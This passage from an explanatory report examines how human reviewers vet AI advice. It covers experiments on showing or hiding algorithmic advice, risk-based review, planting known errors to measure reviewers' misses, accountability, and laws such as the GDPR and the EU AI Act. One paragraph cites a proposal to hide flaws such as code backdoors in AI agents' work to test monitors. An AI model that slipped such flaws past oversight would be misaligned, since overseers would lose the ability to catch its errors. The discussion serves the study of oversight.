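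These results come from recombined data, and the participants were not gatekeepers. In a live system, the first person might take less care because she knows a colleague will settle any disagreement. The rule also works only for questions with two possible answers. Two replies to a patient will rarely match word for word, but a reviewer could independently answer the key question, such as whether a client qualifies for a benefit, and compare her answer with the draft's conclusion.

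### Showing advice only when it should help

An algorithm can also decide whether to show a person the AI's advice. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online workers in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). Each worker read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each one was to violate the terms of their pretrial release. A risk algorithm made its own estimate. A second program, trained on 6,250 predictions people had made in an earlier experiment, compared the two and showed the worker the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that doing so would improve the worker's answer.

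The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.75. The last column shows how often people switched to the algorithm's exact estimate after seeing that it differed from their own.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Switched to the algorithm's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
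| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate than theirs | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The program showed its estimate in 37% of cases and made the right choice between showing and hiding it 74% of the time. The last row shows how much people could gain if that choice were always right, which is impossible in practice because nobody knows in advance which estimate is better.

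People who saw advice less often were more willing to follow it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. But people who saw advice at random times scored lower than those who always saw it, so scarcity alone didn't improve their predictions. The program did better because it usually picked the right moments to show advice.

The program also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people using the program wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for those who always saw the advice. A court that worries most about missed risks might prefer to always show the advice, despite the lower average score.

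In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) changed what the algorithm recommended as well as when it made recommendations. Participants in an online game decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Every engineer was a good hire, so participants needed help only with applicants for sales jobs, 60% of whom were good hires, and communications jobs, 40% of whom were.

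An ordinary predictive algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants were good. The alternative algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. This changed the recommendation for one personality type from "hire" to "don't hire", because fewer than half of its applicants were good once engineers were excluded. Other versions gave no recommendation for some types.

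The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when uncertain. People using it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. An algorithm that is less accurate by itself can therefore lead to better decisions when people use it. It is also riskier, since anyone who followed it blindly would turn down good engineers. The game gave people and the algorithm neatly separate information, which rarely happens in real work.

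People may also treat an AI's advice differently if it sometimes gives none. Wolczynski and colleagues told some of their 455 participants that an AI would advise them on financial decisions only when its input would be useful. In fact, it withheld advice on two of the eight decisions, chosen at random. The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

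Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 53.3% when the AI sometimes stayed silent and 38.2% when it always gave advice. Among other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The silence seems to have kept the self-rated experts interested. When their first answers were wrong, those who always got advice became less willing to accept it as the session went on, while those who sometimes got none did not.

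The researchers suggest that weighing advice tires people who already have a firm opinion, and that silence gives them a rest. Their measure of mental effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether these people would also have accepted wrong advice more often.

None of the three experiments involved gatekeepers. If the results carry over to them, an AI that prompts reviewers sparingly may keep their attention, since most reviewers probably consider themselves experts. Many end users don't consider themselves experts, and a service that often gives them no answer may make them less willing to use the answers they do get.

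### Categories in place of scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether people make better decisions when they see less detail from an AI. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, who judged real past applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. An AI estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. For each application, specialists saw the full score, saw only whether it was above or below a cut-off, or had no help from the AI.

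| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| The full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Nothing | 68% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Hiding the exact score helped because specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. A specialist who leans towards refusal may not change her mind for a score of 51, but a "yes" looks the same to her whether the score is 51 or 100. Specialists also decided about 7% faster when they saw only a yes or no, with the cut-off at 50, than when they saw the exact score.

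The cut-off should depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Both kinds cost the specialists the same, so they should have approved any applicant who was more likely than not to repay. If approving a bad loan cost four times as much as refusing a good one, the right cut-off would be 80. The results for cut-offs of 30 and 70 show that a bad choice can leave people no better off than without the AI.

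The specialists were deciding for themselves, and they had no useful information that the AI lacked. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 82% of the time, so anything that made them defer to it more was likely to help.

A gatekeeper has to notice when the tool is wrong, but a plain "yes" doesn't show whether the answer is close to a coin flip or nearly certain. A third category for uncertain cases might work better, though Dreyfuss and Hoong tested only two. Automated systems at the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already sort applications into categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible".

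### Reviewing by risk and by sample

Reviewing every output spreads a gatekeeper's time evenly, although some outputs are much more likely to be wrong than others. The worked model illustrates why this matters with a gatekeeper who passes 90% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Users are right 60% of the time on their own and follow the advice they see 68% of the time.

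Suppose the organisation can identify a risky fifth of the outputs, in which the AI is right only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the rest. The gatekeeper is 5 times as likely to block a wrong output as a right one. That is well above the ratio of 1.6 she needs to do more good than harm among the risky outputs, but far below the 12.7 she needs among the others.

| Outputs the gatekeeper reviews | Accuracy of users' decisions |
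|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| All | 80.0% |
| The riskiest fifth | 81.2% |

A gatekeeper can do more good by reviewing only the riskiest fifth of a tool's outputs than by reviewing all of them, because she no longer blocks right answers in areas where the tool is reliable. She could also use the time saved to check the risky outputs more carefully. An organisation might measure risk by subject, by the tool's confidence or by the harm an error would cause. For example, a question about a drug dose may deserve review even if the tool usually gets such questions right.

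A risk score will miss kinds of error that nobody designed it to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of payment checks in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI was relatively poor at detecting errors, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. Even when the AI caught every error it was able to detect, the combined approach brought 27 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 21 when only flagged cases were reviewed.

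A gatekeeper can review all the risky outputs and a random sample of the rest. Checking the sample won't stop many errors, but it shows how common they are among the low-risk outputs. If 5% of those outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. The organisation can move a subject to full review if the sample contains too many errors. As in a silent trial, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how reliably reviewers can find the right answers.

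Direct evidence from working gatekeepers seems scarce. The SNAP study is a simulation, and the main trials of LearnLM and g-AMIE had a person check every message. Citizens Advice could provide useful data by comparing the Caddy answers it checks with a sample of those it doesn't check.

### Measuring false passes with planted errors

An organisation needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss to choose well between these designs, and many organisations may not know this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public information, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field.

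An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to the review queue and counting how many they pass. The system must then stop these planted outputs from reaching users. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies whose staff oversee AI agents. Testers would hide flaws in the agents' work, such as a backdoor in computer code, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The paper does not report results from such a test.

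Biro and colleagues used this method in their simulation, where doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. A clinic could run the same test during normal work, when doctors are busier and don't know they are in an experiment.

Estimating a reviewer's rate of false passes precisely takes many planted errors. If she passes 20 out of 50, her true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way would take about 370 planted errors, so a small team may have to pool its reviewers' results.

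The organisation should also plant outputs that it knows to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but the test did not measure how often they criticised sound passages. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where information had been removed from the paper, so an audit of human reviewers should include omissions too.

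With both kinds of planted output, an organisation can also estimate how accurate the tool is in everyday use. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary outputs that the reviewer passes, $r$ the share of right planted outputs that she passes and $w$ the share of wrong ones. The tool's accuracy is then

$$q = \frac{a - w}{r - w}$$

If a reviewer passes 90% of the right outputs planted to test her, 50% of the wrong planted ones and 86% of ordinary outputs, the tool is right about 90% of the time. This estimate holds only if the planted outputs are about as easy to judge as real ones. Obvious planted errors would make both the reviewer and the tool look better than they are.

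Results for one tool may not hold for another. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by face recognition software. The rate at which they accepted false matches varied nearly twofold across four commercial algorithms, even when the algorithms performed about equally well. An organisation that replaces or updates its tool should therefore repeat the audit, even if its reviewers stay the same.

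Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example based on Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer stops checking once fewer than 15% of outputs are wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, adding about six planted errors to every 100 real outputs would give her slightly more to read but make careful checking worthwhile again, provided that missing a planted error has the same consequences for her as missing a real one.

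## Who answers for vetted advice, and what the user is told

A reviewer has more reason to check carefully if she must answer for the errors she misses. Whether she should also answer for the harm those errors do to users is a separate question. Responsibility might be a reason to have a human check, or to object to one, regardless of whether the check makes the advice more accurate.

### What the human is there to do

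Laws often require a human in the loop without defining that person's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles, which the table applies to a gatekeeper.

| Role | What a gatekeeper in this role does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes wrong answers, adapts right ones to the user's situation and counters bias |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the service when the tool breaks down |
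| Justificatory | Gives the user reasons for the advice |
| Dignitary | Shows respect by having a person attend to the user's case |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility for the advice |
| Stand-in | Shows that the organisation has done something about the risks, whether or not it helps |
| Friction | Slows the service down |
| Warm body | Keeps a human in a job |
| Interface | Helps the user put questions to the tool and understand its answers |

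These roles call for different powers. A gatekeeper who corrects errors must be able to change the output. One who explains the advice must understand it but doesn't need to be able to change it. One who is there to take the blame only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. They recommend that lawmakers state which role they want, or at least require a system's designers to do so.

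### Someone to hold responsible

When advice causes harm, someone should have to explain what happened and compensate the victim. A language model can do neither, but a person who had the final say can explain, and a court can order her to pay. Crootof and colleagues accept that such a person may be responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to decide.

Many gatekeepers lack at least one of these. A tutor supervising LearnLM at full capacity had 11 to 22 seconds for each draft. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty reply. Courts generally judge negligence by what a reasonable professional would have done, so a court might excuse a doctor who missed an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed, and the patient would then get nothing from her. If the court held her to a higher standard, it would punish her for failing at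 something most doctors can't do.

Crootof and colleagues use two terms from earlier work for people in this position. A "liability sponge" takes the blame for an accident. A "moral crumple zone" takes it in a way that protects someone else, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

Their examples include the USS John McCain, a US destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to another station by accident. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed almost $500 million over ten years to fit its destroyers with a revised version of the system.

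A captain has far more authority over his ship than a reviewer has over a chatbot, so the case for blaming the reviewer is weaker still. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should consider how effective each arrangement is before assigning responsibility. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people outside the loop, who make the choices that determine whether an AI product is safe. It notes that contracts often limit the liability of the companies that create these products, making it harder for injured people to recover their losses.

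The best argument for holding reviewers personally responsible is that it keeps them careful, but an employer who is liable for bad advice can create the same incentive by auditing them. Only the employer can give reviewers more time or replace the tool. An injured user is also more likely to get compensation from an organisation than from one of its staff. Since an organisation can accept liability for advice nobody has reviewed, the need for someone to answer for harm is a weak reason to have a gatekeeper.

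### A professional's duty, and a person to question

Doctors and lawyers owe the people they advise a duty of care, and their professions can discipline them if they breach it. A patient who gets AI advice through her own doctor therefore has protection she might not have if she used a chatbot alone. Her doctor also knows her history and can tell when a sensible-looking answer doesn't suit her.

This argument is weaker when the reviewer is a stranger. Someone who clears hundreds of messages a day may know nothing about the recipients, and whether she owes each of them a full professional duty may depend on local law and the terms of the service. Professionals also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Crootof and colleagues note that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI will assist doctors, not replace them. Protecting doctors'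 jobs does not benefit patients if more patients are harmed as a result.

A human can also give reasons. According to Crootof and colleagues, people need to know the reasons for a decision to accept or contest it. They cite a study in which decisions seemed less legitimate when AI played a larger part, although the source of the data mattered far more.

A patient who asks why she should stop taking a drug needs the medical reasons, and a doctor who has checked the advice can give them without knowing how the model produced it. The objection that people often invent reasons after the fact therefore matters less for advice than it might seem. But a doctor who approved the message in ten seconds would have to work out the reasons on the spot, and might only then discover that the advice was wrong.

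An organisation can give users someone to question without reviewing any outputs, for example by putting a phone number on every AI answer. Staff would then spend time only on people who call. But a user who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to call.

Some people also think it is disrespectful to let a machine make an important decision about a person. This concern applies less to advice, because the user still makes the decision. A gatekeeper, however, makes an additional decision about the user by choosing which answers she may see.

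### What the user never sees

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that work on human oversight focuses on the professional who uses the AI and pays too little attention to the person affected. That person needs room to understand, question and reshape the decisions others make with the AI's help.

The paper is mainly about AI systems that steer people towards one future and hide the alternatives, but a gatekeeper can hide alternatives too. Suppose a tenant asks how to avoid eviction, and the AI suggests negotiating with the landlord and applying for a hardship payment. The reviewer isn't sure about the payment and deletes that part. The tenant receives sound advice about negotiating but never learns that she might have qualified for money. She can't challenge the deletion, and the deadline to apply may pass before anyone else mentions the payment.

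Such losses may be common. In the worked model, the gatekeeper for the 90% AI withheld 14 of every 100 outputs, and 9 of those 14 were right. Users can't complain about a withheld answer if they don't know it existed.

*The Illusion of Opting* proposes that institutions keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit it, and keep alternatives visible until people make an irreversible commitment. A gatekeeper could apply this by saving the original draft with her reason for changing it and letting the user ask for a second opinion.

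A gatekeeper can tell the user that an answer was withheld, and why, without showing the answer. Caddy's supervisors already do something similar with their comments. Choosing from a short list of standard reasons, such as "the source may be out of date" or "this needs a specialist", would take a reviewer little time. This approach addresses the strongest objection, which is that some outputs should stay hidden. Showing a patient the wrong dose, even with a warning, defeats the purpose of withholding it, because people give considerable weight to advisers they have reason to doubt.

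Edits are harder to disclose because marking every change would give the user too many trivial notes. The typical change to a LearnLM draft was only a few words long. A reviewer could instead disclose only the edits that remove an option or reverse a recommendation.

### When the check is little more than a claim

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safer without disclosing its possible weaknesses. "Human in the loop" makes sense in robotics, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. Most AI decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase reveals little about what the human sees, when she can step in or whether stepping in makes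 any difference.

Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, argues that these policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. An ineffective human check can therefore do more damage than letting wrong answers through, because it may also persuade people to accept the tool in the first place.

A case described by Crootof and colleagues shows how little human review can guarantee. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system named MIDAS, which accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. But someone who heard that a person had checked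 the accusation against her would have had little reason to trust it. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim. They say that if the human has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. That goes too far, because a check can work even if nobody has measured its effect. Tutors in the LearnLM trial read every message and changed many of them, though the trial didn't measure what they added. It is reasonable to expect an organisation that advertises a human check to publish what share of outputs its reviewers see, how long they spend on each and how many planted errors they catch.

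Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly warns that human review of government AI can become "procedural theater". Several US states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, are building rules for public-sector AI that draw on measures such as human review. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still spot a system's failures after using it for a long time.

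### What the law asks of the human

Some laws require human oversight, while others relax a requirement when a human is involved.

| Law | What it says about human involvement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protects people from decisions made solely by automated means | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
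| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o) | Exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device | December 2016 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Exempts some AI-written text from labelling after human review | August 2026 |
| California's AB 3030 | Exempts AI-written clinical messages from a notice after human review | January 2025 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Most advice falls outside Article 22 because the user decides what to do with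 it.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could add a reviewer who approves everything. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the law doesn't explain how to judge the quality of a human review. Regulators and courts have partly closed the loophole. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Wilson and colleagues also overstate the problem when they suggest that human involvement removes all GDPR protection, since people can still, for example, ask for a copy of their data.

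Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch or how long she must have for each case.

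These duties have not started yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that a 2026 amendment moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring and education as examples of these systems, and human oversight as one of the delayed duties. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties behind the delay partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A general advice chatbot may fall outside both groups.

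The Act also entitles people to some information whether or not a human is involved. An organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that it is using the system. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by such a decision ask what part the system played in it.

Under the US rule, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional is not a medical device if she can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient doesn't qualify for this exemption, and neither does software that analyses medical images.

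The rule therefore treats the professional as the safeguard. It covers whether the software allows her to check the advice, but not whether she does. A developer may be able to avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration by putting a clinician between its tool and the patient. The clinician's review of the tool's output then replaces the regulator's decision on whether to allow its release. If clinicians miss most of the errors, as they did in Biro's simulation, patients could be worse off as a result unless the hospital tests the tool itself.

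### A label that disappears after review

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI wrote or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act as exempting text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and is not affected by the delay to the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, makes clear that the delay does not affect most of the Act's transparency duties.

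DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm with an AI avatar on its website. The firm must tell customers that the avatar is an AI. If it also publishes AI-written market commentary on matters of public interest without substantive human review, it must label the commentary too. Once an editor has reviewed the commentary and the firm takes responsibility for it, the firm no longer has to label it. Private advice from the firm to one customer would not normally fall under the rule for published text.

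California's AB 3030 covers private messages. When a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must say so and explain how to reach a human provider. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The patient may then receive neither the notice about the AI nor instructions for reaching someone with questions.

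Both exemptions have a reasonable basis. Readers don't expect to know who drafted every article or letter, and if an expert has checked a text properly and takes responsibility for it, the use of AI matters less. A label could also put people off good advice.

The reader sees the same thing whether the review was careful or careless. Suppose a Californian clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted messages a month. Skimming each for ten seconds would take staff about 28 hours, while reviewing each for two minutes would take about 333. If a skim counts as reading and reviewing, either option lets the clinic drop the notice, so the exemption gives it no reason to spend the other 305 hours. The risk of malpractice claims does give it a reason, but only for errors that patients are likely to discover and trace to the message.

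The EU exemption creates a similar incentive for publishers. They could be fined 3% of turnover, according to the headline of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, so a publisher who dislikes the label has a strong reason to claim that a review took place. The Commission's guidelines try to set a minimum standard by requiring a substantive review rather than a cursory check, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Any material change by an AI after the human has signed off also ends the exemption. A publisher who has people vet a set of answers and then lets an AI rewrite them for different readers could therefore need the label again.

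A regulator can't judge the quality of a review from the finished text. Records of edits are weak evidence, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to change and a careless one may make trivial edits. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would provide better evidence, but a small clinic may not be able to plant enough of them.

A simpler solution is to keep the notice after review and make it more informative. A message could include a phone number and a note that an AI drafted it and a nurse reviewed it. EU law already has a compromise for deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a deepfake in an obviously artistic or satirical work still needs a disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil the work. A notice that mentions both the AI and the reviewer might not reduce uptake much, since the German bank's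 customers followed a banker's advice about as closely when they knew she had used an AI.
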